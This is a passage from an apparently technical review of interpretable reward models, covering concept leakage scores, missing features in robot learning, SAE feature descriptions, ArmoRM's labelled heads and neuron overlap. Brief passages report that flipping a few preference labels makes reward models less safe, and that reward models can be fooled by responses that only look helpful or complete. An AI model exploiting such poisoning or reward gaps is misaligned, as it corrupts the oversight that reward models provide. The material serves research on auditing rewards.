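Their definition extends to groups of features, such as the sine and cosine of an angle. Features may mix within a group as long as a person can predict how the group responds. They give no formula for this predictability, which depends on the person, and leave it to user studies. They say that approximate alignment is usually enough, and that even perfect alignment doesn't guarantee understanding, since people get confused or overloaded.

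### Features that carry more than their names mention

Training features on labelled concepts gives them names in advance, which seems to avoid the problem. Concept bottleneck models do this. They first predict named concepts from the input, then predict the final answer from those concepts alone. A reward built from labelled heads has the same structure.

However, a feature can predict its named concept perfectly and still contain something else. This is called concept leakage. Suppose that engineers train a feature to say whether the cup is tilted, and count any value above 0.5 as a yes. The feature they get is

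f = 0.1 + 0.6 × (1 if tilted) + 0.2 × (1 if far from the laptop).

The feature's value is 0.1 or 0.3 for an upright cup and 0.7 or 0.9 for a tilted one, with the higher value in each pair when the cup is far from the laptop. It therefore separates tilted cups from upright ones with 100% accuracy. But if a user gives "tilted" a weight of −5, the reward falls by 3 when the cup is tilted, as intended, and also by 1 when the cup is safely far from the laptop.

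Real models do similar things. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates leakage with a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it predict that a person is male. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe a more serious possibility, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model learns to encode information about spread in the grade. When a doctor corrects the grade, the recommendation then changes for reasons unrelated to grade.

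#### Scores for leakage

MIG would notice the leak in the cup example, because two features now carry information about distance. But MIG also penalises features for correlations that exist in the world. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, therefore compare learned features with the true labels instead of demanding independence. For each pair of concepts i and j, they train a small network to predict concept j from feature i, and another to predict concept j from the true label of concept i. Their oracle impurity score (OIS) summarises the differences in AUC between the two:

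OIS = (2/k) × √(sum of squared differences over all k² pairs), where k is the number of concepts.

Suppose half of the cups are tilted, half are far from the laptop, the two are independent, and distance has a clean feature of its own. The tilt feature predicts distance with an AUC of 1, while the true tilt label predicts it with an AUC of 0.5, a difference of 0.5. The other three differences between feature and label AUCs are 0, so the OIS is 0.5. A related metric, the niche impurity score, measures information about a concept that is spread across several features that each seem unrelated to it.

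Parisini and colleagues use mutual information instead. Writing cᵢ for the true concept, ĉᵢ for the feature trained to predict it and y for the final answer, they define

concepts-task leakage (CTL) = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

interconcept leakage (ICL) = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))),

and average each one over the concepts or pairs. CTL is the extra information a feature has about the answer, beyond what its concept should have. ICL is the extra information two features have about each other.

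In the cup example, let y be whether the situation is acceptable, which requires the cup to be both upright and far away. The entropy of y is 0.811 bits. The true tilt label carries 0.311 bits about y, but the leaky feature carries all 0.811, so the feature's CTL is (0.811 − 0.311)/0.811 = 0.62. Its ICL with the clean distance feature is 0.71. Features that exactly copied correlated labels such as "helpful" and "correct" would score 0 on both measures, although their MIG was only 0.47 in the earlier example.

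Another advantage of CTL is that it can detect a leak from a factor that isn't on the list of concepts, such as the spread of a cancer, if the factor affects the answer. ICL and the OIS only measure information about concepts on the list.

#### What the leakage scores predict

Parisini and colleagues tested the scores by replacing a model's predicted concepts with the true ones and measuring how far its accuracy fell below that of a classifier trained on true concepts. Two models trained on pictures of 3D objects got every concept and every final answer right. When given the true concepts, one still did as well as the classifier, but the other fell 67 percentage points short because it had been relying on leaked information.

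CTL's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight dataset settings. The OIS had a lower correlation in every setting, and practically none on images of skin lesions (−0.06). It also gave clearly nonzero scores to models that pass on only a yes or no for each concept, even though such models cannot leak in this way.

This evidence is more relevant to users than most of the evidence for disentanglement scores, because users would correct concepts in practice. But here a program made the corrections, and it always had the correct value.

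A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL and ICL for four kinds of concept model, each trained once. One had almost no leakage (CTL 0.0017, ICL 0.0000) because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A reward model with clean named features would score just as well if it computed its reward separately from them.

A feature's value may also depend on the wrong part of the input. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tests whether a concept prediction depends on the part of the image that contains the concept. The OIS and the niche impurity score could not distinguish models whose predictions depended on that part from models whose predictions didn't, because both scores only compare predictions with labels, without altering the image.

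Two of the causes of leakage that Parisini and colleagues identify matter especially for rewards. The first is an overly simple final stage. Leakage rose in 7 of 9 groups of models when the model had to use a weighted sum of the concepts but the true answer was not a linear function of them. A reward that is a weighted sum has this restriction by design. If the user minds tilt only when the cup is near the laptop, a learner that trains features and weights together can fit that preference only by distorting the features.

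The second cause is a missing concept. When the researchers removed a significant fraction of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 groups.

### Missing features and the robotics account of alignment

Robotics researchers have studied missing features most directly. In their work on human and robot representations, Bobu and colleagues start from the fact that a person and a robot observe the same situation differently, the person through eyes and ears and the robot through cameras and joint sensors. Each turns the observations into a representation of what matters for the task, φ_H for the person and φ_R for the robot. They set four requirements for φ_R:

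1. It captures everything relevant, so that some reward built on it matches what the person wants.
2. It leaves out what is irrelevant.
3. The person's representation is easy to recover from it, with little human effort.
4. People can interpret it.

Their formula for alignment, which the first section described in words, is

ψ = −min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·(number of robot features),

where the sum runs over situations, F is a linear transformation and λ sets the penalty for extra features.

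Suppose the user cares about the cup's distance from the laptop, its tilt, and its height above the table, because a cup that falls from higher up makes more of a mess. The robot has perfect features for distance and tilt. If height is independent of both and has a variance of 1, the best guess from the robot's features is always the average height, so the formula gives an average squared error of 1 whatever F is.

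MIG and DCI would both be perfect if the evaluator's list contained only distance and tilt. The formula counts the missing height as an error because it compares the robot's features with the person's. It also gives the shuffled distance the full error, as if distance were missing, because its correlation with the real distance is 0. But nobody can write down φ_H. If an evaluator could list everything the user cares about, they could add height to the list of true factors, and MIG would fall to 0.67.

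So the difficulty is finding out what is missing, and the main evidence is the person's behaviour. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that a robot can track which reward is most likely without accounting for the possibility that all its candidates are wrong. It proposes that the robot estimate how well any of them explains what the person does. In the usual model, the probability of a person's input grows with exp(β × reward), where a large β means the input strongly favours high reward. The robot infers β together with the weights. If the person pushes the arm down towards the table and neither distance nor tilt changes, no weights can explain the push, and the estimate of β is low.

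Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, explain why this signal is hard to interpret. A low β can also mean that the person is clumsy, or that the robot has the right feature but learned it badly. The opposite error, in which the robot explains the input with the wrong feature, is worse. If the push also happens to bring the cup closer to the laptop, a weight on distance can explain it, and the robot learns that the user wants the cup near the laptop. The more features a robot has, the more easily it can make this mistake with any one input. Only more input, and more varied input, will eventually reveal that a feature is missing.

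Users can also tell the robot what they care about. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to edit the features of a linear reward after a spoken correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!". The model can add a feature for the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronics, and drop a feature for a bowl that doesn't matter. Broadening helps because distance from the laptop may be a perfectly separated feature even though the user is thinking of distance from anything that coffee would ruin. In simulated grid worlds, where the worst possible behaviour scores 0 and the best scores 1, a method that could only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow.

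A rival definition of alignment does without named features. In *What Matters to You?* (2023), Tian, Xu and colleagues define a robot's representation as matching a person's if, for any three videos, the two agree on whether the second or third is more like the first. The robot learns its representation from people's rankings of videos and then rewards behaviour that resembles a preferred example. The first experiments used simulated people. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), Tian, Wu and colleagues used real people's rankings to correct, among other things, a robot that picked up bags of chips by squeezing the middle. Their method needed a fifth of the usual number of rankings.

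This is a good way to get the right behaviour, and it can capture preferences that nobody has put into words, but it doesn't produce features that a user can edit. Rotation leaves all distances between points unchanged, so if similarity is measured by straight-line distance, the rotated cup features give the same similarity comparisons as the distance and tilt features for every set of three videos.

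### Whether users can learn an unfamiliar feature

Features arguably needn't match the concepts people already have, because people can learn new ones. Bobu and colleagues welcome this possibility. A robot may have learned something useful that the person hasn't, such as a new way to use a tool, and it could teach the person by showing examples labelled with its own features.

How many examples this takes depends on how the features relate to what the person already knows. Marconato and colleagues consider ℓ independent yes/no concepts. If the features are aligned with the concepts, the number of examples needed to match them grows in proportion to ℓ, because changing each concept once shows which feature changes with it. If the features are a complicated but reversible scrambling of the concepts, matching them can take up to 2^ℓ examples. For ten concepts, that is roughly 10 examples in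 the first case and up to 1,024 in the second. These counts are for matching two sets of variables and don't measure how people learn, but they suggest that the reply works best when the features are already nearly aligned with the concepts.

Teaching also seems the wrong remedy when the features are scrambled versions of familiar concepts. A user who memorised that the shuffled labels run 4, 1, 3, 5, 2 would still have no weight that rewards distance. Similarly, learning that z₁ means "far and tilted" would not let a user double the tilt penalty without changing two weights. Anyone who knows the translation well enough to teach it can instead write software that applies it and shows the user distance and tilt.

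The reply is stronger for a feature that has no familiar equivalent but behaves in an orderly way. Suppose a robot has a feature for the strain on its weakest joint, which the user has never thought about. From recordings sorted from low strain to high, the user could see that strain rises when the arm reaches far out with a full cup, and a single weight on the feature would then be enough to discourage high strain. Experiments are needed to test whether people really learn such features from examples, and a later section covers them.

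Examples help less with a leaky feature. In the cup example, tilting the cup changes the feature's value three times as much as moving it away from the laptop, so a user comparing examples of low and high values will mostly see upright and tilted cups, and the name will seem right. Examples can't help with a missing feature, because no weights on distance and tilt will keep the cup close to the table, however well the user understands those two features.

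## Scoring features by how well a written description fits

Most of the scores so far need labelled factors or concepts, which nobody has for the tens of thousands of features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds inside a language model. Researchers instead have a language model describe what a feature seems to respond to, then measure the feature's fidelity, which is how well that description predicts the feature's activity on new examples.

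### From examples to a score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of tests for SAEs, follow what has become the standard procedure:

1. Run a large body of text through the language model and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a second language model some of the texts that activate the feature, and ask for a short description.
3. Collect new texts, some that activate the feature at various strengths and some random ones that don't.
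4. Give a language model only the description and the new texts, and ask which of them activate the feature.

The score is the share of correct answers, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes as (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]. Here M is the number of texts, yₘ is 1 if text m activates the feature and 0 if not, and ŷₘ is the model's prediction. The term 1[ŷₘ = yₘ] is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. If half the texts activate the feature, random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

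*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested descriptions of 100 units of a network, using ten texts on which each unit was active and ten on which it was silent. The average score was 0.87 for a network trained to keep few of its units active and 0.67 for an ordinary network of the same width. Twenty texts per unit are enough for an average over 100 units, but someone putting a weight on a single feature needs many more. If a description is right 87% of the time, its score on 20 texts has a standard error of 7.5 percentage points.

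The score has several variants, which Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe:

| Variant | What the language model has to do | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the feature responds to each word | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Pick out the texts that activate the feature | Accuracy or AUC |
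| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature | Accuracy or AUC |

Simulation came first, but it is expensive. Most researchers now use detection or fuzzing.

The score also depends on the test examples, because a description written from a feature's top-activating excerpts fits those excerpts best. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports clearly lower scores on random excerpts alone than on a mixture of random and top-activating ones.

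A score from a balanced test set can also overstate how reliably a description predicts activation when the feature is rare. Suppose a description is right about 90% of active texts and 90% of silent ones, for a score of 0.9, and the feature is active in 1% of all texts. Out of 1,000 texts, the description correctly picks out 9 of the 10 active ones but also wrongly picks out 99 silent ones, so only one in twelve of the texts that fit the description activates the feature. This hardly matters for comparing two SAEs, but it matters to a user who treats the description as a rule for which responses a weight will affect.

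### Describing what raters prefer

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to differences between two responses, because preference labels compare responses. It uses seven preference datasets, excluding questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems.

An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's and train an SAE on the differences. The SAE has only 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A positive value means that response A has more of what the feature represents, and a negative value means that response B does.

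GPT-5 looks at five pairs of responses for which a feature has high values and describes what sets the two responses in each pair apart, for example "uses emojis". It does this five times for each feature, with different pairs. To score a description, a smaller model reads 300 new pairs on which the feature is active. It answers +1 if the description fits response A better, −1 if it fits response B better, and 0 if neither. Fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the feature's values. If the values on four pairs are 2, 1, −1 and −2 and the answers are 1, 1, 0 and −1, fidelity is 0.95. The researchers keep the best of the five descriptions and drop the feature if that description's correlation is not statistically significant.

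With the SAE, average fidelity was 0.33, and an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed per dataset. When the researchers replaced the SAE with principal components, the directions in which the differences vary most, average fidelity was 0.13 and an average of 4.9 features passed.

Still, a correlation of 0.33 is low, accounting for only 11% of the variance in a feature's values. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 tests, a feature can pass with a correlation of about 0.18. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because the answers have only three levels. If a feature's values were normally distributed, a model that always named the right response would get a fidelity of only 0.80. Movva and colleagues also point out that a low score can come from a poor description or an unreliable annotator as well as from an unclear feature.

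#### Whether the features explain preferences

The researchers next predicted people's choices from the features with a logistic regression,

P(A preferred) = σ(α + Σ βᵢzᵢ),

where zᵢ is the value of feature i for the pair and α is a constant. Apart from that constant, this is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in reward written as a weighted sum. The average AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data and 0.5 for guessing. A list of 32 features therefore recovers about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

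The share was 93% for LMArena, a site where visitors vote on chatbots' answers, but only 30% for HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Someone who read every feature found in HH-RLHF would still not know most of what a reward model learns from it.

One of two checks against human judgement used Community Alignment, a dataset in which some raters had written down why they preferred a response. A language model compared 5,000 of these reasons with the features active on the same pair of responses. At least one of the four active features matched the reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. But the model was instructed to ignore direction, so liking a response because it discussed AI would count as a match for "does not discuss AI". The result suggests that the features concern things raters think about, but it does not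 show that a user who read the descriptions would give each weight the right sign.

For the second check, three machine learning researchers from outside the team rated 47 features that predicted preferences. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. A feature counted as interpretable if its description was clear and the rater thought it would be easy to tell whether a response fitted it. The raters were judging the wording, so a clear description would pass even if it didn't match the feature.

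#### Voters who dislike refusals

The features were most useful on LMArena. The feature with the largest effect was described as "refuses user's request". With length held constant, a response that refused more than the other response in its pair was 31 percentage points less likely to win than one that refused less. The researchers read the pairs with the highest values for this feature and found that the losing response had usually been right to refuse a toxic request, while the winning response often supplied unsafe content.

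They then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, and trained a reward model on the corrected data. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, the original model was right 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. The model trained on the corrected data was right 46.2% of the time, and did about as well as the original on everything else.

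This was in effect a successful audit of the data, though not of a finished reward. The description didn't have to be right everywhere, because the researchers looked at examples first and acted only on the most extreme pairs, the kind GPT-5 was given when it wrote the description.

In Inverse Constitutional AI, a rival method, a language model proposes principles directly from the preference data, then judges which response fits each principle better. The description defines the feature, so there is no gap between them. But the principles proposed for LMArena didn't include the preference for unsafe answers. Across five datasets, 28 of the method's top 50 features significantly predicted preferences, compared with 43 of the top 50 from the SAEs.

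In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) look inside a trained reward model instead of at its data. They find the SAE features whose activity differs most between chosen and rejected responses, and GPT-4o rates each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. On 500 random features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. They agreed about a feature's topic, which is easier to get right than when the feature will be active. The researchers kept 32 features rated 5 and used them to find the preference pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers. Flipping the labels of a few of those pairs made newly trained reward models much less safe, with little effect on ordinary chat.

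### Same data, different features

A user who learns what a set of features means would like those features to stay the same when engineers retrain the SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small language model, with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE to a feature in the other, and counted the pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Of the 32,768 features, 42% were shared, and the figure was 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B.

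Fidelity doesn't reliably identify the shared features. Features that appeared in more of the SAEs had better descriptions on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. One of these, which responds to "the" and other words common in formal and legal writing, scored 0.91, although its closest match in the other SAE was a punctuation feature.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. An average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than in the earlier test, probably because their SAEs were smaller and they compared only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between smaller SAEs. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable features had perfect detection scores 4.5 times as often as the unstable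 ones. Descriptions of the unstable features mostly mention fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing these features also damaged the language model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered nearly the same set of directions in every run, so they were not pure noise. The rotated cup features are a small example, since z₁ and z₂ cover the same plane as distance and tilt. A new random seed in effect chooses new axes for the unstable features, so users would have to reset any weights they had set on them.

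Movva and colleagues compared two runs of their 32-feature SAE on HH-RLHF, trained with different seeds, and found that a feature from one run generally had a close match in the other. They give examples of these matches but don't report how many features matched.

### Good scores for random networks

A high fidelity score does not show that an SAE has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of language models of several sizes with random numbers, erasing what the models had learned. They then trained SAEs on the resulting activations and scored 100 features from each by fuzzing. In the larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained networks. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave every word a new random code each time it appeared.

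A likely reason is that a random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time. The SAE can then find features that respond to single words, and these are very easy to describe. The researchers measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different words. This spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Its features scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. This is limited evidence against the scoring method, because the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, could still learn freely. Another version is a stronger test because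 it kept the encoder's random weights and let training adjust only the decoder and each feature's activation threshold. Roughly 30% of those features still scored above 0.7.

These results undermine fidelity as evidence that an SAE has discovered how a network works, but they matter less for rewards. If a feature responds to one word and is described that way, the description is correct even if the network is random, and a user could safely put a weight on the feature. But people seldom have preferences about single words. A set of word detectors can easily outscore a set containing "flatters the user" or "admits uncertainty", which are harder to describe exactly but much closer to what people care about in a response.

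### Choosing between SAEs

SAEBench addresses this weakness by comparing more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics, including the description score. One metric tests how well a single feature predicts a known concept, and another tests how much of the language model's performance survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A third checks for general features with unexplained gaps in when they activate. The other four test whether changing or removing the features for one concept leaves other concepts alone. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, was slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight metrics. Karvonen and colleagues say that description scores often distinguish poorly between designs. All eight metrics run automatically, so none tests whether a person can use the features.

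Chanin measured how small a difference the description score can detect. The same SAE, scored five times with different random choices of features, averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Two SAEs scored once each would therefore have to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. That is quite precise, but similar SAEs differ by even less. The score couldn't reliably distinguish four SAE variants that differed in one setting, with three training runs each. The average correlation between different metrics' rankings also fell, from 0.44 for very different SAEs to 0.08 for these similar ones. The description score can separate a sparse network from an ordinary one, but it is a poor way to choose between two reasonable SAEs.

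### What a description can leave out

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a short description rarely captures everything a feature responds to. They recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and looking at examples across the whole range of a feature's values.

An SAE tends to leave a general feature silent when a more specific one is active, which makes gaps likely. Suppose one feature responds to words that start with S and another to the word "snake". When "snake" appears, the SAE can use one active feature instead of two by leaving the S feature silent. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption. They describe a feature that is active on 95% of words starting with S and, for no obvious reason, silent on the rest.

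The gap would barely lower the score on the usual test. Suppose a tenth of all words start with S. Silent words then make up 90.5% of all words, including the 0.5% that start with S but leave the feature silent. The description "starts with S" is correct for every active word and 99.4% of silent ones, for a score of 0.997. In a reward, the equivalent would be a penalty on "insults" that doesn't apply to one particular slur. To find the gap, a tester would have to look for texts that fit the description but leave the feature silent.

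Scoring can also overlook weak activations. Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 in 1% of responses, all of which fit its description, and a strength of 1 in another 20%, which don't. Averaged over all responses, the first group adds 0.1 and the second adds 0.2, so two thirds of the feature's total contribution to the reward comes from responses that don't fit the description.

A description can also name the wrong one of two properties that usually occur together. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems, and found a few features that separated the two groups. However, 99% of the high-reward attempts contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. Length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning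 section together separated the groups with an AUC of 0.70. The researchers concluded that the features mostly reflect whether the answer is complete. On such data, the description "sound reasoning" could predict a feature's activity almost as well as "finished answer", and a user who trusted the first description would end up rewarding wrong answers because they were complete and boxed.

Finally, fidelity covers only the features that an SAE finds. When Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, three of four SAE designs recovered 7–9% of them, almost all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An auditor would particularly want a feature for some rare requests, such as those for help with a poisoning. What an SAE finds also depends on how many features it is set to learn. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found 24 distinct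 features when they used 32, and 72 when they used 128.

### From a description to a weight

Even an accurate description of a feature may not tell a user which weight to choose. In Community Alignment, a response that emphasised sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to win. The description seems right, but the examples suggest that these responses lost because sustainability was irrelevant to what the user had asked. One rejected response answered a request for stylish formal outfits with advice to rent or buy second-hand. It seems less likely that the raters didn't care about the environment, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A user who copied the negative weight would also penalise sustainability in answers about recycling, and no single weight would be right for both kinds of question.

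Other descriptions don't make clear whether a feature should be rewarded or penalised. *SparseRM* (2025) predicts preferences from SAE features that already have published descriptions. Four of its ten most important features for a test of truthfulness have descriptions related to whether a statement is correct. One of these, "WRONG, untrue remarks", could mean that the feature responds to false statements or to text that calls something false. Someone who wants honest answers would penalise the first and perhaps reward the second. The description might predict the feature's activity well under either reading if false statements and corrections tend to occur in the same texts.

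Descriptions of style are easier to act on. The feature that most divided Community Alignment's raters was a preference for paragraphs over lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues gave each rater a personal weight on this one feature, learned from the rater's choices in up to 16 conversations. This improved the AUC for predicting the rater's other choices by up to 1.1%. Because a program set the weights, the experiment doesn't show whether raters could have set them themselves after reading the description.

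## Whether a named feature moves the reward as its name says

A user who raises the weight on a feature named "safety" expects the reward to favour safer responses. That expectation combines three claims, and each one needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
| --- | --- |
| The feature is active on text about safety | Predict its activity on new text from the name alone |
| It responds to nothing except safety | Hold safety constant, vary everything else and see whether the feature changes |
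| Changing it changes the reward as expected | Intervene and compare the reward before and after |

Fidelity scores test only the first claim. Suppose the "safety" feature detects refusals. Many responses to dangerous requests are refusals, so the name predicts the feature's activity fairly well. But the feature is also active when a chatbot refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process, so raising the feature's weight would increase the reward for that refusal too. It would not increase the reward for a response that explains which cleaning products never to mix, because that response is safe but not a refusal.

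The result of the last test depends on what the tester changes. Raising the feature's weight by 0.5 always adds 0.5 times the feature's value to the reward, so the only open question is which responses have a high value. Rewriting a response to make it safer is closer to what the user cares about, but the rewrite can change the reward through any feature. Changing the feature's value inside the model isolates the feature, but may put the model in a state that no real text would produce.

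### ArmoRM's nineteen labelled heads

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model built from 19 labelled heads. The heads use a frozen Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that was already an ordinary reward model. Each head is a linear regression that predicts one kind of rating from the frozen model's internal vector at the end of the response.

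Five heads predict human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from the HelpSteer dataset. Another five predict GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, plus its overall score, from UltraFeedback. One head predicts whether a response is safe, five concern code, and three predict general quality scores from other datasets.

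A second network, the gating network, sets the weights. From the internal vector at the end of the prompt x, it computes 19 weights gᵢ(x) that are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is

R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x)·rᵢ′(x, y),

where rᵢ′ is head i's score after a correction for length. Wang and colleagues trained the gating network on pairs of responses, some judged by people and some by GPT-4, while keeping the heads fixed. The idea is that a prompt that invites a dangerous answer should put a lot of weight on safety, and a maths question should put little. ArmoRM therefore has no single weight on safety for a user to check. An auditor would have to look at the weight over many prompts.

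Most of the heads' scores rise with verbosity, and the weights can't cancel this out because they can't be negative. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract some of the verbosity score from every head, rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ·r_verbosity, and choose λᵢ so that the rank correlation with verbosity is 0 on UltraFeedback. The correlation may not be 0 on other data. Suppose that helpfulness and verbosity scores both have a variance of 1 and an ordinary correlation of 0.6 on the reference data, so that λ is 0.6. On a set of prompts where their correlation is only 0.2, the corrected helpfulness score has a correlation of −0.38 with verbosity, so a user who raised the weight on "helpfulness" there would get shorter answers.

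ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better response, while an ordinary reward model of the same size scored 83.6. This is good evidence that ArmoRM's final score is reliable, but RewardBench doesn't test whether each head tracks the attribute it is named after.

#### How far the heads overlap

Some of the overlap comes from the ratings themselves. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that human ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.85 in the original HelpSteer and 0.94 in its successor. The heads overlap even more. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compares the correlations in the datasets' ratings with those between ArmoRM's scores for responses that a language model generated:

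| Helpfulness and … | Correlation in the ratings | Correlation in ArmoRM's scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.853 | 0.982 |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.635 | 0.912 |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.635 | 0.870 |

The increase isn't necessarily a fault. Ratings contain random errors, which lower their correlations, and a regression averages much of this noise away. The two columns also cover different responses. But all the heads use the same internal vector, from a model trained to predict overall preference, so they may well partly measure a general sense of quality.

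Whatever the cause, the overlap limits what a user can do by changing the weights. If helpfulness and correctness scores both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.982, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.19. Moving all the weight from one to the other would hardly change which responses score highest. The user also has two helpfulness heads to edit, because Wang and colleagues kept similar attributes separate when different raters had scored them under different instructions.

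### Neurons shared by helpfulness and harmlessness

Overlap between scores doesn't show whether the model computes them in the same way. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked inside reward models in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained reward models on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half, and both. They did this for six small language models with three random seeds each, which gave 54 reward models.

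In each model, they picked the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets shared about 50% of their combined neurons, so if the sets are equal in size, two thirds of each is also in the other. Randomly chosen sets with the same number of neurons per layer shared 30%. The excess is real but hard to interpret, because a neuron that is highly active on all text would be in both sets even if it had nothing to do with either goal.

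The interventions are more informative. Setting the harmlessness neurons to zero in the harmlessness model lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 percentage points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. Doing the same to the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness model lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness by about 5. In the model trained on both, removing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, while removing the neurons specific to one goal lowered it by at most 1.2.

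Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-goal model into the combined model. They scored each test +1 if the two transplants moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, so the same neurons seem to carry conflicting information. On helpfulness tests the average was −0.04, which is close to no pattern. The models were versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are much smaller than ArmoRM, and larger models may have more capacity to represent the two goals separately.

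The same experiments suggest that a reward model's name can be misleading. On one set of pairs in which the worse response only looks helpful, the model trained on helpfulness was right 23% of the time and the one trained on harmlessness 65%. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training makes a model harder to deceive. But the harmlessness model was right on only 18% of ordinary, easy helpfulness pairs. It may simply prefer whichever response looks less helpful, which is the better response in the deceptive pairs.

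### Why contributions and effects differ

For a single response, it is possible to calculate how much each part of a reward model adds to the score. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Every block adds its output to a running total, and the reward is the product of the final total and a fixed vector w. Apart from a rescaling step at the end, the reward therefore splits exactly:

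r = w·(initial vector) + Σ w·(output of each block) + constant.

*reward-lens* compared these contributions with the effects of intervening, in ArmoRM and in a single-score reward model called Skywork. Both models have 64 blocks, two in each of their 32 layers. For a pair of responses, the library replaces one block's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one, reruns the rest of the model, and records how much the reward changes. It then ranks the blocks separately by contribution and by effect.

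| Test pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average rank correlation | −0.256 | −0.027 |

If contributions were a good guide to effects, these correlations would be close to 1. The two can differ for two reasons. First, a later block may use an earlier block's output. Suppose an early block detects a refusal and writes a 1 into an entry that w ignores, and a later block reads that entry and adds 5 to the reward. The early block contributes 0, but removing its output lowers the reward by 5. Second, a later block may compensate when an earlier block's output is missing, so removing a block that contributes 2 may have no effect on the reward.

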